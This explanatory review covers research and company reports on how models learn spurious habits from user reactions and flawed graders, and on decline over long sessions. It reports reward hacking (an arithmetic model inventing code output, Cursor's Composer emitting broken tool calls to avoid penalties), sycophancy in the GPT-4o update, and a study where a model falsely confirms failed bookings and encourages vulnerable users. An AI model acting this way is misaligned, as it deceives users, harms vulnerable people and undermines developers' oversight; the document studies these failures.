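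Training can also increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward. Suppose all corrections score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections average 0.5 and agreeing answers average 0.3, and very light training reduces agreement. But at $\beta=1$, the exponential gives so much weight to the few high-scoring answers that agreement increases.

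In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how grading errors that depend on the answer affect learning. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using fresh answers and a grader that knew the right result. They then made the grader accept any answer that contained a chosen word. The model improved for a while and then stopped when the word was "Certainly", but its accuracy collapsed when the word was "python". Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for accurate grading. Moderate random grading errors only delayed learning.

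Words that tended to appear in wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start. If they were rare, they usually faded before the model could exploit them. Words that tended to appear in right answers spread and then caused a plateau, because once every answer earned a reward, the reward no longer favored better arithmetic.

The grader's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Limiting this tolerance to overestimates alone or underestimates alone reduced the number of grader errors but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently missing in one direction.

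Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. When the grader rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. In user feedback, undeserved praise may therefore be more dangerous than undeserved complaints, at least when the model can learn how to elicit the praise. For example, a Meta model trained on real user feedback learned to say "bye".

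### Missing cases, small batches and bundled features

Like Cursor's Tab, the assistant can't learn about answers it never gives. If it always adds a summary, $p(1-p)$ is zero and users' reactions have no effect on the habit. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training also can't create a kind of answer that starts with zero probability. The developer can also lose outcomes after users have reacted, by discarding part of the log. Cursor had a version of this problem when Composer learned to make broken tool calls.

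Even a randomised experiment can mislead when it is small. Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers, a random half of them with summaries, and users thank it a quarter of the time whether or not there is a summary. The difference in thank rates between the two halves has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so a gap at least that large would appear by chance in roughly a third of such batches. With 5,000 answers, the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points. Answers also have many features. Among 100 irrelevant features, each present in half of the 50 answers and independent of the others, about five would show a gap of more than 24 points.

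The experiment also randomises whole answers rather than individual features. Suppose the assistant associates day-first dates with formal British English, so its drafts that use them are usually more formal too. Training on approval from users in Lisbon would then make both day-first dates and formal language more common, although the users cared only about the date. More data won't separate the two features if they always occur together.

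In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader rewarded the word "python", but the model also adopted behaviour associated with that word. It could have kept its correct working and inserted the word somewhere. Instead, it learned to write Python-like code, follow it with an invented output, and report that output as the answer.

### How a habit fills the next log

Once a model has learned to produce a feature more often, its next log will contain more of it. Suppose fine-tuning on thanked answers has taught the assistant to add summaries to 68% of its answers, whether the request is easy or hard. In the next 1,000 conversations, 680 answers have summaries, and users thank the assistant for 170 of them. Users also thank it for 80 of the 320 answers without summaries. Both rates are 25%, so the original correlation between summaries and thanks has disappeared.

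However, 170 of the 250 thanked answers (68%) still contain summaries, and fine-tuning on the thanked answers again would teach the model to continue as before. A developer who looked only at the new log would find nothing wrong and couldn't tell that the model used to add summaries to only 20% of its hard answers.

The outcome is worse if the developer keeps using a reward model trained on the first log. That model keeps giving higher scores to answers with summaries, so their frequency approaches 100%. At 99%, a log of 1,000 answers contains only ten without summaries, and users thank the model for two or three of those. That is too little data for a new reward model to correct the old one. Learning from fresh reactions also becomes slow, because the expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers with summaries. This product is 0.25 when half of the answers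 have summaries and 0.0099 when 99% do, so if users began to find the summaries annoying, the expected correction would be about 25 times weaker.

A common habit might spread even if the reward has no errors. In the simplified setting that Rad and colleagues analysed, when several kinds of answer are equally good, GRPO eventually settles on whichever was most common at the start. A style that an earlier round of training had made slightly more common could therefore displace an equally good alternative.

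### Shortcuts in post-training data

Experiments on post-training data confirm that models learn accidental patterns. Developers assemble this data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigates what else models learn from the mixture. Much of the work used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published all its training data.

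Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formally worded requests with unrequested computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset. The model also produced answers denying that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and it had apparently learned to reject questions phrased that way even when the premise was true.

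The researchers then changed the training data to test whether it had caused the behaviour. Models wrongly rejected fewer true inventions when the training set had fewer of the false-premise examples, or when it also included correctly answered questions about true inventions. In a second test, they studied the model's tendency to end solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appeared in 93% of the relevant training examples. Models trained on the same kind of problem, but with the phrase removed, never used it.

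Some of these patterns reduced accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, which made up 6.8% of the examples, problems often contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and solutions often used a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 couldn't run Python, so it invented the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got more answers wrong. This happened even after reinforcement learning on mathematics with automatically checked answers, which should have discouraged the habit.

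Later training stages strengthened some learned patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Increasing the model's size from 8 to 405 billion parameters generally didn't remove them either. Commercial models from late 2025 behaved similarly. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The training data of these models is private, so the cause is less certain.

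This is strong evidence for the fine-tuning route, since changing the examples changed the behaviour. It doesn't test learning from reactions, because the models were imitating answers that developers had chosen. But a log of user conversations also mixes different kinds of request, which gives a model many accidental patterns to learn.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted such a pattern. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements of fact and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. For instance, statements about a place's country used a different sequence of parts of speech from statements about an artist's genre. They then asked the models for the same facts using the pattern of a different type.

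| Share of facts completed correctly | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pattern from another type of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Replacing key words with their opposites hardly affected the answers, while changing the grammatical pattern roughly halved the success rate. Larger models were no less dependent on the pattern. But the experiment was unusually likely to encourage this shortcut, because all the sentences described only a vague association between two things, so the grammar was one of the few clues to which fact the researchers wanted. Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in GPT-4o on some tasks, but called those results speculative because they didn't know what data OpenAI had used.

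A spurious correlation planted in the training data doesn't necessarily get stronger when a model learns from its own answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They selected the reviews so that every positive one mentioned ambiance and no negative one did, and the models learned to treat the word as a sign of a good review. The models then labelled new reviews and trained on their own labels, using five methods to produce or choose them.

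Across 173 self-training runs, the shortcut became weaker in half and stronger in the other half. The average change was close to zero, much as the summary habit stays at 68% in the invented example. Two other methods trained models to respond the same way with or without a misleading cue. Matching the models' internal activations increased reliance on the shortcut by 9.5 percentage points on average, while matching their outputs reduced it by 13.2 points. With 20 runs each, neither method had a statistically significant tendency to help or harm.

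The result for sycophancy was different. To create it, Africa and Mani used about 20 examples in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The user was always right, so the examples fitted the rule "confirm correct answers" and the rule "confirm whatever the user says" equally well. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

Self-training then made this worse in about three quarters of runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's rate of agreement with wrong answers rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points, but the rate hardly changed in the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. When models trained on a single answer per prompt, without scoring or revising it, sycophancy didn't increase on average. This suggests scoring and revising answers favoured agreement, although only one of the five methods was significantly worse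 than the simpler procedure in a direct comparison.

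## What have models learned when trained on users' reactions?

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have all described training a deployed model on real users' reactions and getting behaviour they didn't want. These cases are more realistic than experiments with planted shortcuts, but their exact cause is usually less certain because companies rarely change one thing at a time.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn more hearts. They chose hearts because hearts predicted better than thumbs whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of the responses they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying, while the same difference in thumbs up went with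 5% higher odds.

Only about 0.1% of responses received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model to predict a heart from the response and up to ten turns of conversation. Meta had already compared ten versions of its chatbot in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. Across these ten versions, the reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in the rate of hearts.

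Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
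| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. Hearts were so rare that the aggressive version gained only about 280 per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's improvement ran from 0.7% to 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treated every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

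The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual formula for preference models, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version also ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more.

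The goodbyes were probably a result of confounding. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get a heart. People often give a heart as they leave, which is when an assistant normally says goodbye. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to say goodbye in the middle of conversations.

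But goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase. Even if saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The problem here is a flawed reward. Users may really have liked the warmth, but a heart given for warmth is little evidence that an answer is correct. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

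Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that the reward model didn't simply favour long responses. They found the goodbyes by reading the models' output, which they acknowledge doesn't scale. Their remedy was to keep the weight on hearts low. The moderate version didn't repeat its goodbyes, though it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. They also suggest optimising for hearts only among responses with high helpfulness scores, but left this for future work.

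### Meta's character chatbots

Meta found similar problems with other reactions when it developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The main reward came from annotators who compared responses. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

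Several of the reasons involve confounding. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, much as they gave hearts to goodbyes. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between activities, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognising, for example, a romantic role-play instead of judging the response. Reward models also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation.

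Delayed reactions made the reward flawed. Users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, but they did give one to the answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs therefore scored long answers higher than questions, even when the question had made the good answer possible. Meta ended up using predicted reactions only to help choose responses for supervised fine-tuning.

Version 12 showed how a reward model can mislead even when annotators supply the main reward. In tests on users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. But a second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, and in the A/B test the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded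 that training had pushed the model towards responses that the first reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two reward models' results, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

Version 12 also used far more emojis, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emoji use. Emojis probably weren't the whole problem, because their use had already jumped in version 11, which increased engagement among active users by 18.2%.

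In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may have favoured cheerful wording, which increased emoji use as a side effect.

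The project succeeded overall by Meta's own measure, which was engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased it in week-long A/B tests. But people can spend longer with a chatbot without benefiting from it, and an A/B test of engagement can't show whether they benefited.

### Replies and clicks

An earlier experiment compared several reactions that a chatbot could aim for. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict different reactions, using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, and people's replies to them. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate responses to each conversation, and software chose the one with the highest predicted score. BlenderBot's own weights stayed fixed.

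Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with BlenderBot's usual ones, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they were controversial or unfriendly. The second column shows the share of comparisons the chosen response won minus the share it lost.

| Reaction used to choose responses | Net wins (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
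| User replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User replies joyfully with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

When a system chose responses that were likely to get a reply, its responses became more controversial and unfriendly, and crowdworkers liked them no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the system may have been provoking people into answering, but they didn't measure whether the chosen responses got more replies. If provocation does attract replies, the reward was flawed, and a randomised experiment wouldn't have corrected the flaw.

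Joyful replies were a better signal. Using them halved the rate of controversial responses, and crowdworkers preferred the results. But Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could also steer a chatbot away from serious subjects such as social injustice.

Training on clicks can also reward inaccuracy. *PushGen* (2025) describes a language model that writes phone notifications promoting videos. People were much more likely to click when a notification mentioned a celebrity or a specific number. Reinforcement learning on clicks could make the model favor these details so much that its notifications no longer matched the videos. The developers therefore postponed reinforcement learning. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to write notifications, and a reward model to choose between them. They plan to add content checks before using clicks to update the model's weights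 more directly.

### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, has more concrete feedback to learn from, such as whether the user keeps its code. Each five-hour training cycle uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current version. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

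Training also taught Composer to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began producing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. On tasks where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a normal attempt earns an average of −0.6. An attempt with a broken call is discarded and has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training makes the failed normal attempts less probable and the alternatives more probable, so broken calls can become more common without ever earning a positive reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data and giving them a negative reward.

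Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward function gave it an incentive to keep asking however rarely it edited, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The problem was a flaw in the reward function rather than missing data, and Cursor changed the function after noticing the drop through monitoring.

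Meta's heart reward, by contrast, made its model ask fewer questions. Questions usually help a model produce a better result, but neither company's reward measured that benefit.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulations, because a model can exploit any weakness in how a company collects and scores data. But they also argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and object when a model doesn't help, while a simulation just gives it a higher score. In their view, if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempt to cheat becomes a "bug report" for the developer.

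Meta's experiment shows why that condition matters. The aggressive version said unnecessary goodbyes to real people, yet it still received far more hearts in the A/B test. Someone annoyed by an early goodbye could withhold a heart, but 99.9% of responses received no heart anyway, so the annoyance would barely affect the results. Meta's staff had to find the problem themselves. Composer's reward for edits didn't correct its excessive questions either.

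Cursor's argument is stronger for programming than for conversation. Programmers can run the code and will eventually notice if it doesn't work, and Cursor records whether they keep it. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Part of Meta's trouble may have come from training against a reward model, which can be wrong about how people would react to a new response. Training on direct reactions avoids that error, as *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues for a system that recommends videos. In A/B tests, training on users' actual behaviour increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model. The difference is small, and watch time doesn't measure whether people were glad they had watched, so a developer still has to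 decide whether users' behaviour is a good measure of quality.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

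OpenAI published two explanations, which differ on the role of users' ratings. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models to behave. It attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting enough for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the ratings as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. Willison (2025), a software developer and commentator, was surprised that this use of the ratings appeared to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. The two explanations are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as selecting training examples, but neither mentions this.

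The second explanation is also more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

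If the ratings were responsible, the most likely fault was a flawed reward, because people sometimes approve of a response just because it agrees with them. But neither explanation includes the weight of the new signal or the result of training without it. The ratings might have caused most of the sycophancy, or they might have mattered only because other changes had weakened the main reward. This case therefore doesn't prove that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes a model sycophantic.

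How the tests failed is better documented. OpenAI's automatic evaluations and A/B tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the winning version had done well in A/B tests because people returned to ChatGPT more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

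OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem two days after the full release. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since wider use revealed what the tests had missed. But by then the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, which took effect quickly, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the A/B results are good.

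### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

An average reaction can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on simulated users' positive and negative ratings. They used simulated users partly because exposing real people to such models would raise ethical problems.

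In one test, the assistant tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The reward was flawed because it depended on what users believed at the time. Users would have given very different ratings on the day of a flight, when they discovered they had no booking.

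In another test, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs again. The researchers made some users easy to influence and had them reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

Feedback from the other 98% of users offered little protection because a model can learn different behaviour for different contexts, just as it can learn to write dates differently for people in Lisbon and Chicago. The users' descriptions indicated who was easily influenced, so feedback from independent users mainly taught the model how to treat independent users. The researchers got similar results without describing the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as the model had some other way to tell them apart.

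Two attempts at prevention had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy test, even when it made up to 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully often helped, and it stopped the false booking confirmations. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

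These lessons were easier to learn from the simulations than they would be from a real log, because simulated users reacted far more consistently than people do. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. In one, users who followed bad advice always had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. The experiments show that a model can learn to target a small group, but they didn't measure how often this happens in commercial systems.

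The results suggest that ordinary tests could miss this harm. The most harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement in the therapy test, the differences disappeared completely. Adding safety data improved some models' scores on these tests, but those models still encouraged vulnerable users.

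## Does performance fall over a long session when the weights stay fixed?

Models with fixed weights often answer worse late in a session than at its start. A developer who updates a model during a session and sees its answers deteriorate therefore can't blame the updates yet. The developer first has to test the original and updated weights on the same questions, both in a fresh context and after the same recorded session. Suppose the results were as follows:

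| Share of questions answered correctly (invented) | Fresh context | After the long session |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 80% | 60% |
| Updated weights | 77% | 55% |

Performance falls from 80% at the start of the session to 55% at the end, but the original weights also lose 20 of those 25 points. Comparing only the start with the end would therefore overstate the effect of the updates, which lower performance by 3 points in a fresh context and 5 in a long one. An updated model also writes different answers into its own session, so measuring the total effect of the updates requires a second session with frozen weights.

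A growing context can also improve performance. The agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested got better over a stream of tasks by keeping past attempts in their context.

### Tasks spread over several messages

Recent models still do much worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 414 tasks covering mathematics, programming, database queries and tool calls. The researchers also lengthened the conversations, either with changes that should have made no difference or by changing one requirement.

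| How the model received the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| The same information over several messages | 55.4% |
| Several messages, plus two clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| Several messages, plus a change that the user proposes and accepts | 49.9% |
| Several messages, plus a change that the user proposes and rejects | 47.4% |

In one task, a user is buying four bags, considers buying two instead, and decides against it. The total should stay at $300, but a model that applies the rejected change will answer $150. The new errors often contained such rejected or outdated details. A rejected proposal lowered accuracy to 84.2% even when the whole task was in one message, so distracting text causes some errors without a long conversation.

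Programming scores fell less than scores on the other tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna's programming score fell only from 96% to 93% when the information came in pieces, while its database score fell from 94% to 43%. But the two harmless clarifications cut Claude Sonnet 5's programming score from 88% to 58%.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the models got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a 33% drop in a later test of models from GPT-5 onward, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

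Laban and Hayashi also asked whether the models had lost ability or reliability. They ran each task ten times and calculated two quantities from the scores $S$:

$$A=P_{90}(S)\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, is the 90th percentile score, which measures how well the model does in its good runs. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. If a model's good runs score 95 and its bad runs 80, its unreliability is 15. If the scores become 85 and 40, its good runs are only slightly worse, but its unreliability triples to 45. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but success depended much more on how a particular conversation happened to go.

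### How a conversation goes wrong

In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours to reach 60. If the user hasn't mentioned the melting yet, a model may answer three hours, and that answer is still in the context when the user adds the missing fact. Laban and Hayashi found that models often gave full answers too early and then relied on them too much. The models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Long replies probably hurt performance further by adding more of the model's own assumptions.

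GPT-4o solved 59.1% of tasks when the user gave the information in pieces over several messages, and 76.6% when the user then restated everything in a final message. It solved 90.9% when it got all the pieces in a single message with no conversation before it. The final message contained the same information in the last two cases, so the earlier conversation probably caused most of the 14-point gap between them.

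A model's errors also become its input when it revises its own work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised programs over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the program lost behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in performance to misunderstanding between user and model. GPT-5.2 solved more than 90% of the tasks from complete requests but 48.5% from conversations. Its score rose to 72.6% when another model first rewrote each conversation as one complete request, following rules learned from a few failed conversations.

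Their own experiment conflicts with their further claim that, because users leave out necessary information, larger models and better training can't close the gap. By the end of the experiment, the user has supplied every detail, and the rewriting model often recovers the full request. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training models on their own output recovered 75% to 100% of the loss on mathematics tasks. The decline under fixed weights is therefore a baseline for judging weight updates, and some updates reduce it.

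Software around the model can also lose information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that require combining several facts. Without a search tool, answer quality was 17% lower in conversation. With a search tool, the drop was 11.7% when the tool searched for all the user's messages together and 16.3% when it searched only for the latest. A message such as "it was created by the same person" is a poor search query on its own.

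### Facts that change over a long text

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAKS, a benchmark that tests whether models keep track of changing facts. Models read a long text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and answer the same questions after every chunk. The correct answer changes 4.7 times on average, as it might when a character moves house. Of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on synthetic stories, with 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on 39 novels, with 76.7%.

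Accuracy was lower at later points in the text. It fell more on the synthetic stories, where the evidence for an answer usually appears only once, than on the novels, which often return to the same facts. In a closer analysis of the synthetic stories, models gave a wrong answer after an earlier right one at 27% to 39% of the points tested, even though the fact hadn't changed. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering raised its accuracy from 43.2% to 56.2%. It missed far fewer changes altogether, but was slightly more likely to get an unchanged fact wrong after getting it right earlier.

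In the basic version of the test, the model doesn't see its earlier answers, so its own mistakes can't explain the decline. Distracting text is a likely cause, but some questions also get harder as the text goes on. For instance, counting how often something has happened involves more events near the end. Some models also had context windows too small for the whole text, so the software cut off the oldest chunks. Fetching the 30 most relevant chunks for each question hardly changed average accuracy, although 30 chunks still contain about 60,000 tokens.

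### Speech models over 20 minutes

Some speech models break down within ten minutes. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. The models chatted with a simulated user about everyday topics, and a judge model rated each minute of conversation from 1 to 5. Between the first minute and the tenth, PersonaPlex's score fell from 4.90 to 1.08 and Raon-SpeechChat's from 4.62 to 1.03. Human ratings of a sample showed the same trend.

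The researchers then ran 20-minute sessions with the same weights, but software kept only the opening prompt, the first moments of dialogue for some models, and roughly the last ten seconds. In minutes 8 to 10, PersonaPlex scored 4.28, up from 1.29, and Raon-SpeechChat scored 3.76, up from 1.63. A third model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, had stopped responding in two thirds of its ten-minute sessions, which ended them early. With the older context removed, none of its sessions ended early, even over 20 minutes.

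Some decline remained. Raon-SpeechChat's score fell to 2.98 in the last two minutes. In minutes 8 to 10, MiniCPM-o 4.5 still failed to start replying in time in 30.5% of cases, and its typical delay had grown from 0.19 to 2.29 seconds. The researchers suspect that drift builds up in the model's internal states. This is plausible because the model processed each second of audio while slightly older audio was still in its context, so the older audio's effects could carry forward after the software deleted it.

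Dropping old context carelessly can itself cause a collapse. The speech models Moshi and PersonaPlex normally keep about four minutes of history. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played them recordings of human conversation for up to an hour, and both models eventually spoke gibberish in every run. Keeping the very first entry in the stored history prevented this completely. The gibberish started later when the models kept a longer history. It also appeared when the input was pure silence, so conversation was not needed to trigger it.

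Repetition had a partly different cause. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the models' recent output, the more the models went on to say it. In PersonaPlex, penalizing recently used words while retaining the first entry cut the share of runs with sustained repetition from 90% to 2.5%. These experiments identify causes more convincingly than most studies of text models. But speech models of this kind produce output continuously, even while listening, so a text assistant may not fail in the same way.

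### Length, difficulty and selection

Average quality can fall over a session even when the model doesn't get worse. Suppose 80 of 100 conversations are easy and end after two turns, and the other 20 are hard and last ten. At every turn, the model answers correctly 90% of the time in easy conversations and 50% of the time in hard ones. Average accuracy is 82% in the first turn and 50% in the tenth, because only the hard conversations are left. Real logs have this problem because people keep talking when they haven't got what they need. The simulations by Laban and Hayashi have it too, because they stop once the model gives a correct answer, so their later turns contain only unsolved tasks. This doesn't affect their main comparison, which counts every task in both conditions.

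Average scores can also hide a decline if sessions that go badly end early and drop out of the later averages. MiniCPM-o 4.5's conversation quality stayed above 4 out of 5 for ten minutes, but only among the sessions still running. A better analysis reports how many sessions have failed by each minute. A run that ends for a technical reason, such as a full context window, should count as free of failure up to that point and be excluded afterwards, as Kim, Godiva and colleagues did.

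Later requests may be harder, or harder to grade. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. The follow-ups depended on earlier turns, but the judge model didn't see the evidence the assistant had collected in those turns, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported. Whether performance appears to fall also depends on the baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for speech systems, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% when the information came in pieces. This was lower than the 81.6% it scored when it got the same pieces in one message, but higher than the 70.0% it scored with the original wording.

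Length alone has some effect. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a software vendor, found that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. But length can't explain most of the loss in short conversations. When Laban and Hayashi divided the same tasks into two to eight pieces, two GPT-4o models became unreliable with only two pieces, and dividing the tasks further made little difference.

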